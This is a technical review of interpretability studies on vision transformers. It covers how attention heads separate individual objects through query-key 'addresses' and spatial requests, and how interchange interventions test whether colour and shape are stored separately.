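An attention head that follows contours can link neighbouring patches of one zebra, but it doesn't link the zebra's head to its own hind legs rather than to those of the animal next to it. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues searched eight vision transformers for attention heads that make this distinction. They compared the queries, keys and values that each head already computes, rather than training a same-object probe. They then edited individual queries to see whether the head's attention moved to the other object.

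### Earlier work on queries, keys and values

Queries and keys determine which patches a patch takes information from, and values determine what information it receives, so queries and keys can hold different information from values. Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways*, found such a division in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They linked patches from many photographs into two graphs, one based on how well queries matched keys and the other on how similar the values were, and clustered each graph. Compared against 27 labelled categories, the clusters from values had an mIoU of 25.4 percent, and those from queries and keys had 12.4 percent. Queries and keys did better at separating objects of each category on the left of the image from those on the right, scoring 10.1 percent compared with 5.1 percent for values. But location alone is enough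 to separate left from right, and an image generator may work differently from an encoder such as DINOv2.

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, studied 16 encoders. The score between two tokens depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, which a singular value decomposition splits into simple terms:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(x_i^\top u_n)(v_n^\top x_j).$$

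A term contributes a lot when the reading token points along $u_n$ and the other token points along $v_n$. Tokens therefore attend to tokens like themselves when $u_n$ and $v_n$ are nearly the same direction, and to different ones when the two are at right angles. In many models the two directions were similar in early layers and much less similar in later ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that early heads tend to group similar patches and late heads tend to gather context from other objects and the background. In SimMIM, which learns to reconstruct masked pixels as MAE does, the two directions became more similar in the last few layers.

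They also measured attention on photographs of one odd object among many similar ones. A single mask covered all the similar objects, so attention from one of them to another counted as attention to "the same object". The measurement therefore couldn't show whether a head distinguishes one similar object from another. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) refines the decomposition by measuring how much each term depends on position and how much on content.

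### A test that category and distance cannot solve

Sabri and colleagues built their test from pairs of patches on objects of one category. Both patches in a positive pair lie on the same zebra, while those in a negative pair lie on two different zebras in the same image. For every offset between patches, such as three columns to the right and one row down, the test contains equal numbers of positive and negative pairs.

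Matching pairs by distance removes distance as a cue. Suppose, for example, that an image yields 40 same-zebra pairs and 5 cross-zebra pairs one patch apart, and 5 same-zebra pairs and 30 cross-zebra pairs eight patches apart. Ranking the pairs by nearness gives an AUC of 0.87. After matching, five pairs of each kind remain at each distance, and the AUC falls to 0.5. Matching had the same effect on real COCO pairs, where nearness alone had given an AUC of 0.79.

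Sabri and colleagues reconstructed on ADE20K the procedure that Li and colleagues used to choose training pairs for the same-object probe, and only 1.0 percent of the resulting pairs came from two instances of one category. When they sampled pairs the same way from their own VOC images, checking only whether two patches shared a category gave an AUC of 0.948. A probe can therefore do very well on such pairs even if it often mistakes two zebras for the same object.

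For each model and type of comparison, the best layer and head were chosen on 102 labelled VOC photographs, then tested unchanged on 101 other VOC photographs and 1,414 from COCO. The method uses no trained probe, but it uses object labels to find the heads.

### Where to read and what to carry

They compared the two patches of each pair by the cosine similarity of their whole tokens (the residual stream), queries, keys or values. They also used the attention weights and the query-key score, both averaged over the two directions:

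$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_i^\top k_j + q_j^\top k_i\right).$$

The best comparison involving queries, keys or attention reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the model and dataset, while comparing whole tokens reached 0.55 to 0.63. The table shows the COCO results, with the query-key comparison chosen in advance on the VOC images. All models are base-size.

| Model | Whole tokens | Values | Queries, keys or attention |
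|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.565 | 0.589 | 0.730 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP (trained on captions, like CLIP) | 0.562 | 0.584 | 0.702 |
| Supervised | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

Queries and keys performed better in all eight models, though only slightly in DINO and the supervised model. The best heads were few in most models, and in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE they were in the last layers.

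In these heads, values were better than queries and keys at telling whether two patches shared a category. Values did about as well as queries and keys on average at separating foreground from background, which fits the finding of Rawlekar and colleagues that all three contain object information. The category result is based on only 47 images, but it suggests that these heads use one kind of information to choose which zebra to read from and pass on another kind that identifies the category as zebra.

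This result is more specific than the division that Zhang and colleagues found, because a head can't succeed through relative position alone when offsets are matched. Any information about individual objects in a query is also in the residual stream, because the query is a linear function of the normalised token. This holds even if the cosine similarity of whole tokens mostly reflects other things.

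### The attention address

Two patches can belong together without attending to each other. A zebra's ear and hoof might both read mostly from its torso. Sabri and colleagues therefore compared where two patches direct their attention across the whole image, using the overlap

$$\sum_k \sqrt{\tilde A_{ik}\,\tilde A_{jk}},$$

where $\tilde A_{ik}$ is the attention from patch $i$ to patch $k$ after removing special tokens and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The overlap is 1 if both patches distribute their attention identically and 0 if they have no destination in common. It distinguished individuals better than direct attention in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For DINOv2 on VOC, the AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.873.

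They then reduced each attention pattern to its mean location, the attention address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_k \tilde A_{ik}\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the row and column of patch $k$. If a patch puts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on columns 3, 4 and 8, its address is at column 4.3. A patch with half its attention on column 2 and half on column 12 has its address at column 7, where it doesn't read at all, so the address is only a summary.

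In DINOv2's selected head (head 2 of layer 10), the address alone gave an AUC of 0.870 on VOC. Artificial attention maps that depended only on distance, with the same average reach, tested whether this result came simply from each patch attending to its surroundings. They gave 0.518. Attention maps taken from another image gave 0.523, so the head could also have gained little from absolute position, which would help if, for example, two animals usually stood on either side of the centre.

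If each address belongs to an individual, different parts of that individual's body should share it. To test this, Sabri and colleagues used COCO's labels for joints and facial features to find patches on heads, torsos, arms and legs in 215 images with several people. Positive pairs consisted of two different parts of one person, and negative pairs consisted of the same two parts taken from two people, again at matched offsets.

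| What the comparison uses in DINOv2 | Numbers per patch | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole token | 768 | 0.651 |
| Value | 64 | 0.720 |
| Query | 64 | 0.856 |
| Attention address | 2 | 0.935 |
| Full attention pattern | 196 | 0.945 |

The two coordinates of the address did almost as well as the full pattern of 196 weights. A head and a torso look quite different, so similar appearance is an unlikely explanation, although skin tone or clothing colour could help with some pairs.

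In another test, Sabri and colleagues removed differences in appearance by pasting two pixel-identical copies of a zebra onto a natural background. They used three zebras and three backgrounds, and in all nine combinations the copies had separate addresses in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. When one copy moved, its address shifted by an average of 4.68 patches in DINOv2, compared with 0.98 for the copy that stayed still. Addresses read from the surroundings would also be separate and movable, so this test supports the claim about individuals only when combined with the distance control above.

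### The spatial request

Patches that look different can read from one region if their queries favour the same part of the image. For this to work, the keys must contain information about position. Sabri and colleagues averaged the keys at each grid position over the 102 development images, which mostly cancels the content of individual images. They then fitted the averages with a quadratic function of the row $r$ and column $c$:

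$$\bar k(r,c) \approx g_0 + g_1\,r + g_2\,c + g_3\,r^2 + g_4\,c^2 + g_5\,rc.$$

Each $g$ is a vector with the same number of dimensions as a key. In the head selected from DINOv2, this function accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the average keys, compared with 67 percent for a linear function.

The match between a query and this pattern depends on five numbers, one for each $g$ except $g_0$, which adds the same amount everywhere and so has no effect on attention. These numbers are the spatial request. If $B$ is the matrix with $g_1$ to $g_5$ as rows, then

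$$\theta_i = B q_i,$$

$$F_i(r,c) = \theta_{i1}\,r + \theta_{i2}\,c + \theta_{i3}\,r^2 + \theta_{i4}\,c^2 + \theta_{i5}\,rc.$$

$F_i$ is the score that the query gives each location based on position alone. For example, in a single row of patches with coordinates $c$ centred on zero, the query from a patch on the right zebra might have coefficients of 2 for $c$ and −1 for $c^2$. The score is then $2c - c^2$, which peaks at $c = 1$. For a patch on the left zebra, coefficients of −2 and −1 put the peak at $c = -1$. Without the $c^2$ term, the highest score would always be at an edge of the image.

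Applying the head's softmax to $F_i$ gives the attention that the patch would have if keys contained nothing but this pattern, and the mean location of that attention is the requested destination. Real keys also depend on the image. If $e_j$ is the part of key $j$ that the quadratic leaves out, the full score is

$$q_i^\top k_j = q_i^\top g_0 + F_i(r_j,c_j) + q_i^\top e_j.$$

In COCO images with several people, the requested destination explained 62 percent of the variation in actual addresses, the positions that patches read from. Across all 1,414 COCO test images, its average error was 1.74 patches, compared with 3.36 when assuming that each patch reads from its own position and 2.59 when using the request from another image.

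The request distinguished individuals with an AUC of 0.872 on VOC and 0.823 on COCO, better than direct attention. An untrained network scored 0.517 and 0.537. The two linear coefficients alone reached 0.871 and 0.805, so most of the information about individuals is in how far up or down and left or right each query directs attention. The quadratic terms matter more for predicting where attention lands.

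The request is also a linear function of the normalised token, because $\theta_i = B W_Q h_i$ apart from a constant. A small part of the token therefore contains information about individuals, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that the binding signal occupies few dimensions. This also supports the suspicion that much of their signal encodes location.

### Editing a query

To test whether the request controls attention, Sabri and colleagues took a patch on person A and gave its query the request of a patch on person B. They made the smallest change that achieves this,

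$$\Delta q = B^{+}(\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. As a control, they changed the query by the same amount in random directions that leave the request as it was. They edited one patch's query in one head of DINOv2 and repeated this in all 215 images with several people.

They measured the result as attention to B minus attention to A.

| Condition | Edited head (layer 10) | Head in layer 11 | Head in layer 12 |
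|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.504 | −0.361 | −0.280 |
| Request of person B | +0.222 | −0.251 | −0.242 |
| Control edit | −0.493 | −0.360 | −0.280 |

In the edited head, the patch went from reading mostly from A to reading more from B. Its address moved in the predicted direction in 213 of 215 images. The average shift was 3.68 patches, compared with a predicted 3.81 and 0.40 for the control edit. Using the request of another patch on person A left the preference for A largely intact, at −0.41.

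Part of this effect is guaranteed, because attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so changing the request in the query must change the spatial part of the score. The experiment shows that this part can override the content of the image. However, the edit needed was large, averaging 60 percent of the query's length, and at half strength the patch still attended more to A. The edit also changes the part of the score that depends on image-specific content, so the quadratic pattern may not be the only cause.

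The later heads shifted slightly towards person B but still attended more to person A. The edit redirected one head without making the network treat the patch as part of person B. This is a weak test of whether later layers rely on the request, because the patch's token entered layer 10 unchanged and the layer's other 11 heads still read from their usual places. A better test would change the request of every patch on person A in several heads at once.

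The swap also reversed the preference in DINOv2-Large and in six of the seven other base-size models. In the seventh, the supervised model, the preference for A only weakened. In SigLIP, the requested destination did not predict how far the address moved, apparently because about a third of each patch's attention went to a single patch. Leaving out the two most-attended patches restored the prediction.

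### Grouping patches by request

If patches on one object have similar requests, clustering the requests should recover the objects. Sabri and colleagues used mean-shift clustering, which repeatedly moves each vector to the average of all vectors within a fixed radius. Vectors that end up at the same point form a group, so they didn't have to specify the number of objects in advance. They tested it on 1,587 COCO photographs with at least two objects of one category and scored the groups by FG-ARI, the chance-corrected agreement with the true grouping of foreground patches.

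| What the clustering uses | FG-ARI |
|---|---|
| Full attention pattern | 0.649 |
| Spatial request | 0.615 |
| Final features with patch coordinates added | 0.403 |
| SPOT, a slot model | 0.356 |
| Patch coordinates alone | 0.325 |
| Final features | 0.289 |

Every row in the table except SPOT uses DINOv2. The queries did better than the final features in 84 percent of the images. Adding coordinates to the final features closed only about a third of the gap, so the queries encode more than the position of each patch.

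FG-ARI counts only the patches labelled as part of an object, so splitting the background into many pieces or grouping it with an object doesn't lower the score. The request fragments the background, so it can't produce clean object masks on its own. The method also needed labels to choose the head and the radius. The researchers tried eleven radii on 96 labelled VOC images and kept the best one for each representation. They tuned the radius for the final features too, so this tuning doesn't explain the gap between the two representations.

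The comparison with SPOT is less even. SPOT uses features from the original DINO, and requests from that model score 0.398, only slightly above SPOT's 0.356. The test images also favour methods that separate repeated objects. On all 5,000 COCO validation images, scored with SPOT's code, the request had a higher FG-ARI (0.410 against 0.368), but SPOT's masks overlapped better with the true objects (an mIoU of 0.328 against 0.291).

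The next table compares the models. The middle columns show attention to person B minus attention to person A, before and after the swap.

| Model | AUC of request on COCO | Before swap | After swap | FG-ARI, request | FG-ARI, final features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.644 | −0.24 | +0.09 | 0.398 | 0.194 |
| DINOv2 | 0.823 | −0.50 | +0.22 | 0.615 | 0.289 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.805 | −0.50 | +0.36 | 0.585 | 0.265 |
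| DINOv3 | 0.815 | −0.48 | +0.15 | 0.585 | 0.380 |
| MAE | 0.830 | −0.39 | +0.16 | 0.617 | 0.177 |
| CLIP | 0.769 | −0.54 | +0.31 | 0.511 | 0.209 |
| SigLIP | 0.720 | −0.20 | +0.13 | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Supervised | 0.614 | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.233 | 0.252 |

The supervised results depend on a head that the selection rule picked only 8 percent of the time when the researchers randomly divided the VOC images into new development and test sets. The rule usually picked a head in layer 9, where the swap did reverse the preference but grouping by request remained poor, at 0.273.

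### Why a masked autoencoder looks weak to a probe

MAE has the highest score for the request in both the pair test and grouping, so it clearly has information about individual objects. It is unclear why the same-object probe found very little of this information on ADE20K.

One reason may be that the ADE20K pairs mostly test for information about category and large background regions. MAE's final features group objects poorly, and it has the largest gap between features and request of the eight models. Its information about individual objects seems to occupy a small part of the token, and the request does little to help join background patches.

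Li and colleagues' image preparation may also have affected the results. To match DINOv2's grid of 37 by 37 patches, they enlarged each image for the other models and cut it into several crops. They describe this for CLIP, which processes 16 by 16 patches at a time, and presumably treated MAE the same way. Patches in different crops can't exchange information, and the position embeddings restart in each crop. Two halves of a car in separate crops would therefore have unrelated position embeddings, and two different objects at the same place in their crops could have similar ones. This would hurt any model that separates objects by location. CLIP and the supervised model could partly compensate with category information, which is probably harder to extract from MAE.

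The quadratic probe can decode MAE's tokens under other conditions. It scored near-perfectly on the identical blobs in *I Walk the Line*, where category could not help tell them apart.

MAE's training may also favour heads of this kind. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive learning, which trains a model to recognise different views of one image, with training on masked images, and found that contrastive learning makes attention nearly the same for every query patch. If all patches read from the same place, their addresses can't distinguish two objects. This fits the low scores of DINO, which learns by matching views, and the higher scores of MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which all learn to predict masked patches. CLIP doesn't fit, because it scores well with a contrastive objective and no masking.

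The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that MAE barely separates objects, but it is still unclear why MAE scores low on the probe. Training the same probe on MAE with offset-matched pairs from uncropped photographs would show whether the original pairs and the cropping caused the low score.

### Whether late layers merge identical objects

Li and colleagues found that their probe increasingly treated two identical cars as one object in the upper half of DINOv2-Large, but the zebra copies had separate addresses at layer 10 of 12 in the base-size model. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sabri and colleagues also found a head in layer 22 of 24 in DINOv2-Large that separates people well, with an AUC of 0.955 in the body-parts test. However, they didn't test identical copies in that model.

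Both results can be correct. The late probes may merge the cars because they rely on category. The final features also tend to merge repeated objects, as their low FG-ARI shows. A selected head can still use the small part of the token that differs between the copies, and approximate positions are enough to tell them apart.

The late merging therefore appears to change what dominates the tokens without removing all information about individual objects. It is less clear how much of that information remains in the output. The requests in DINOv2 come from the input to layer 10, and no attention head processes the last layer's output, so the last layers could still remove some of the information before another system receives the tokens.

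### Whether a location counts as an object representation

One could object that these heads represent places instead of objects. Huang and colleagues, however, count location among an object's features.

A patch's own position is weak evidence of which object it belongs to, and clustering by coordinates gives poor groups. A code containing the address the patch reads from is more informative, because distant patches on the same object can share that address. If a zebra's nose is at column 3 and its tail at column 9, both may read from around column 6, while a patch at column 10 on the next zebra reads from column 13. The network must have used information about which patches belong to which animal to produce this pattern.

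Location is a limited label for an object. A child standing in front of a parent may occupy nearly the same region, so the two could have similar addresses. Sabri and colleagues show some touching and overlapping animals with distinct requests, but they don't report a separate score for such cases or claim that the head separates every touching pair. An address also can't identify an object over time. If one zebra walks away and another takes its place, the second may get the same address, so a system that tracks objects through a video would need something else to tell them apart.

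These codes therefore count as object separation, at least for objects in different places. They don't show that the network represents which features belong together. The mechanism could help with this, because if all patches of a red car attend to that car, they receive values from the same object, which might include its colour. But the experiments didn't test colour or any other feature that could be bound in this way.

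## Whether one object's colour and shape are stored separately

The experiments on attention heads tested whether a network keeps two animals apart, but not how it stores each animal's colour and shape. Probes alone can't show that these properties are stored separately, because two probes may read them accurately from the same token while relying on overlapping directions. Editing one property would then disturb the other. Copying one property between images and checking how the network's answer changes gives stronger evidence.

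### Copying a property from one image to another

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on two images, the base and the source. They replace part of the base image's internal vectors with the corresponding part from the source, then let the network finish processing the base. They compare its answer with the prediction of a causal model, a short explicit procedure that the network might be following. For judging whether two objects are the same, the procedure could be to extract each object's colour and shape, compare the colours and shapes separately, and answer "same" only if both match.

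Suppose the base image shows a red square and a blue square, so the right answer is "different". The source image shows a blue circle and a green circle, so its answer is also "different". Copying only the colour of the blue circle into the red square should give two blue squares and change the answer to "same". Copying the source image's answer would leave the answer as "different", and so would copying the whole blue circle, since a blue circle doesn't match a blue square.

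It is hard to find the part of a token that stores the colour. For example, suppose red is coded as 1 and blue as 3, a square as 2 and a circle as 6, and each token stores the sum and the difference of its object's colour and shape codes. Each stored number then depends on both colour and shape.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 2 | (3, −1) |
| Blue square | 3 | 2 | (5, 1) |
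| Blue circle | 3 | 6 | (9, −3) |

Half the sum of a token's two entries is the colour, and half their difference is the shape. Copying the first entry of the blue circle's token into the red square's gives (9, −1), which decodes to a colour of 4 and a shape of 5, neither blue nor square. With colour and shape as the coordinates instead, the red square is (1, 2) and the blue circle is (3, 6). Copying the first coordinate now gives (3, 2), which converts back to (5, 1), the token of a blue square. Apart from scale and sign, the new coordinates come from rotating the old axes by 45 degrees.

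Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that learns such rotations, called distributed alignment search (DAS). The edited token is

$$\hat h = R^\top\big[(I-M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + M\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $M$ is a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each one to keep. The network's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts $R$ until the edited network gives the causal model's answer as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues set the number of copied coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the mask learnable too, with entries that start out as fractions and gradually approach 0 or 1.

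The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, it was up to 100 percent when rotated coordinates were swapped and at most 73 percent when groups of individual units were swapped.

### Colour and shape in fine-tuned vision transformers

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) used DAS on vision transformers that predate DINOv3. Its images showed simple objects on a white background, with 256 possible combinations of 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the models with 16-pixel patches, each object lay within a block of four patches, so no patch covered parts of two objects.

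They fine-tuned each model on 6,400 such images for one of two tasks. In the discrimination task, the model decides whether two objects match in both colour and shape. In the relational match-to-sample task, the model decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, two red squares and two green stars count as "same" because the objects within each pair match. Two red squares and a star next to a cross count as "different".

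To see how the models solved the tasks, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went outside the object. In CLIP, early attention stayed mostly within objects, and this within-object attention peaked at layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task. In the relational task it peaked at layer 5 and was followed by attention between pairs. After that, attention from objects went mostly to background patches, which may store information as the outlier tokens of Darcet and colleagues do. Lepori and colleagues call the within-object phase the perceptual stage and the between-object phase the relational stage.

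| Model before fine-tuning | Discrimination accuracy (%) | Relational accuracy (%) | Two stages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 98.3 | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 98.2 | Yes, less cleanly |
| Supervised | 97.5 | 89.3 | Loosely |
| MAE | 98.0 | 93.4 | No |
| DINO | 95.6 | 87.7 | No |
| None (random weights) | 80.5 | 50.1 | No |

The stages are not necessary for good performance, since MAE lacks them and still beats the supervised model on the relational task. It is also unclear whether the early heads respond to objects, because each object is a compact block of patches on a blank background, and a head that only attends to adjacent patches would look much the same.

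Lepori and colleagues then ran DAS on the residual stream at every layer, separately for colour and shape. They used the same rotation and mask for all four patches of an object, and shuffled the source object's patches during training. For example, the top right patch of one object might receive colour from the bottom left patch of the other. Such a swap can work only if all four tokens represent the object's colour in the same way.

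In CLIP and DINOv2, swapping either colour or shape succeeded in the early layers. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source image, and accuracy did not rise above chance. The information was therefore tied to a particular object rather than spread across the whole image. DINO, MAE, the supervised model and the model without pretraining separated colour and shape less well.

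From about layer 5, the swaps did no better than chance, or worse. This doesn't show that colour and shape had merged, because the objects were already exchanging information by that point, and the network may have made its comparison and stopped using the properties in the object tokens. Every correct swap reverses the original answer, so an edit with no effect scores close to 0 percent rather than 50. In the relational task, about half of the swaps could also succeed by copying the source image's overall answer, which may be why accuracy there stayed near 50 percent in deep layers.

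Lepori and colleagues also tested how abstract the model's comparison was. They took a "different" pair and put the same new vector into the colour subspace of both objects, which should make the model answer "same". The change worked best when the new vector was the sum of two real colour vectors, worked less well for averages, and failed for random vectors. The comparison therefore extends beyond the colours in the training images, but only to vectors related to those the model normally produces.

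The relational task yielded one direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding one of these to a pair's tokens at layer 5 of CLIP reliably reversed the model's classification of that pair, whatever the objects looked like. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the other models did not.

### Intervention accuracy as a disentanglement score

Lepori and colleagues scored property disentanglement by averaging a model's best swap accuracy for colour and its best swap accuracy for shape. This score measures how the network's behaviour responds to an edit, whereas scores based on feature importance measure which dimensions predict which property.

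To see how disentanglement scores relate to generalisation, researchers fine-tuned six models on only 32 of the 256 shape-colour combinations, so that each shape appeared in two colours. They tested the models on familiar combinations, on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours, and on new shapes and colours. Models with higher disentanglement scores did better on all three tests.

But six models is a small sample, and one or two of them strongly influence the result. On new combinations in the discrimination task, the five pretrained models scored between 94.7 and 98.5 percent, and the one without pretraining scored 76.0 percent. In the relational task, CLIP scored 98.3 percent and DINOv2 94.7 percent, while the other three pretrained models scored between 84.0 and 85.3 percent. Lepori and colleagues left out the model without pretraining because it performed at chance. CLIP and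 DINOv2 were also pretrained on by far the most images, which could explain both their separation of properties and their generalisation.

The score also depends on the accuracy it is supposed to predict, because a swap counts as a success only if the network then answers correctly. A model that makes many mistakes on ordinary images will probably fail many swaps too, even if it stores colour and shape in separate places. Lepori and colleagues add that they trained the interventions partly on combinations the models had not seen, which makes a correlation with performance on new combinations less surprising.

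### Training a model to separate the properties

A more direct test is to force a model to separate colour and shape and see whether it improves. Lepori and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on the same 32 combinations with two extra losses.

The disentanglement loss applies at layer 3. One probe predicts shape from half of a token's 768 dimensions, and another predicts colour from the other half. Unlike the errors of ordinary probes, theirs also adjust the network's weights during training. The pipeline loss instead rewards selected heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. In the relational task, it also rewards attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

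| Task and added loss | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, none | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination, disentanglement | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination, pipeline | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Relational, none | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Relational, disentanglement | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Relational, pipeline | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Relational, both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either loss was enough for the discrimination task, but the relational task required both. The pipeline loss improved accuracy on new combinations more than the disentanglement loss did, so separating the properties explicitly is not the only way to generalise. In a further breakdown of the relational task, the disentanglement loss and the reward for attention within pairs together gave 85.6 percent. Removing either of these two from the full set of losses brought accuracy back to chance. (The full set scored 91.4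 percent in this breakdown instead of 94.1.)

The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of separation, because the disentanglement loss also trains the network on labels for each object's shape and colour. These add a lot of information to the "same" and "different" labels it otherwise learns from. Training both probes on all 768 dimensions would provide the same shape and colour labels without requiring separate storage. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would be due to the labels. Lepori and colleagues report no such comparison.

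### Limits of the images and models

The swaps used only images much simpler than photographs. For a harder test, Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table and ran the fine-tuned models on them without further training. CLIP scored 93.9 percent, but all the other models were at chance, including DINOv2 at 48.0 percent. DINOv2's separate subspaces for colour and shape therefore did not help it compare realistic objects, although its attention still showed two stages.

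Fine-tuning may also have encouraged the network to store colour and shape separately, because both tasks require comparing colours and shapes. Pretraining contributed too, since the model without it showed weaker separation after the same fine-tuning. But the results don't show how separately an unmodified DINOv2 stores the colour and shape of a mug on a cluttered desk.

### Whether the model uses the subspace that the search finds

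A successful swap might also mislead because DAS searches specifically for edits that change the answer. It could find a way to control the network through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

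$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

The signal passes only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source input, although the third unit has not changed, because the edit used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

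Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2. A direction in one of its MLP layers reduced the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero. For a direction in the residual stream, the reduction was 140.7 percent before the removal and 127.5 percent after it, where a figure above 100 percent means that the average preference reversed. They conclude that searches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

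Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject the third unit in the toy network, which does carry the signal. Removing the ignored part of that unit's direction leaves only a fifth of its effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything.

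Lepori and colleagues respond to the criticism by noting that they searched only the residual stream. This restriction makes a false result less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their control with the wrong object doesn't rule it out either, because an unused route could also depend on copying from the right object.

A related problem is that an edited token may be unlike any that the network produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They found such shifts with DAS and two other methods in language models. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can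 also activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not activate. Because the colour and shape images include every combination, one could check for a shift by comparing an edited "blue square" token with the tokens of real blue squares.

The score also depends on restricting the search to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. They used such maps to reach 100 percent intervention accuracy on a language task in networks with random weights. Even with rotations, Geiger and colleagues could raise the accuracy of a random network when its hidden layer was very large compared with its input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful comparison, as it is for probes.

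Together, the results make it likely that fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 use largely separate colour and shape information in their early layers. The swaps work in the residual stream, require the same code in all four patches, and succeed for both properties. It seems less plausible that swaps with all these features act through a route the models don't normally use.

### Property directions in slots

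If a representation stores properties separately and additively, the same change of colour should add the same vector for every object. The vector for a blue cube, minus the vector for a red cube, plus the vector for a red cylinder, should then give the vector for a blue cylinder.

Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, tested whether the slots of several object-centric models store an object's colour and shape separately. They made pairs of images in which one object changed in one property, and subtracted the object's slot before the change from its slot afterwards. They compared this difference with the one produced by the same change in another object. On three sets of simple rendered scenes, the average cosine similarity was 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for changes in different properties. When they added a colour difference to another object's slot and decoded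 that slot, the resulting image had the new colour.

A cosine of 0.75 still corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the directions are far from identical. On MOVi-C, which has more realistic objects and backgrounds, the similarity was only 0.22, compared with 0.10 for different properties. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low similarity to slots that cover parts of objects or several objects at once. A model that fails to separate objects can therefore appear to fail at disentangling their properties.

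They also measured how many dimensions each property occupies using the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the collected difference vectors. Four equal values and no others give a PR of 4, while one dominant value gives a PR close to 1. In one model with 192-dimensional slots, colour had a PR of about 7, although the scenes contained 137 colours, and shape had a PR of about 5.

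The LinSlot model uses this structure to find properties without labels. It splits each slot into several blocks and trains them so that the slot is approximately the sum of their transformed values. Swapping a block between two objects can then swap their colours, for example. But these results don't show that ordinary patch tokens have the same property directions.

### Sparse features in patch tokens

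Sparse autoencoders look for directions in patch tokens without requiring pairs of images. They approximate each token as

$$x \approx \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

where the $d_k$ are learned directions, called features, and most of the strengths $a_k$ are zero for any one token. A token on a brown rabbit might activate one feature for rabbits and another for brown.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that a DINOv2 token combines a few landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. This would be a form of property disentanglement, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis with some supporting signs. The paper also describes "Elsewhere" features, which help to classify an object but are active everywhere except on it, so tokens that don't cover an object can still contain information about it.

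*ClasSAE* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv3's patch tokens, labelling each patch with the category of its whole image. In a single illustrative image of a Siamese cat and a terrier, the features assigned to each breed were active on the animal of that breed. However, these two animals differ in category. If both were Siamese cats, a "Siamese cat" feature would presumably be active on both.

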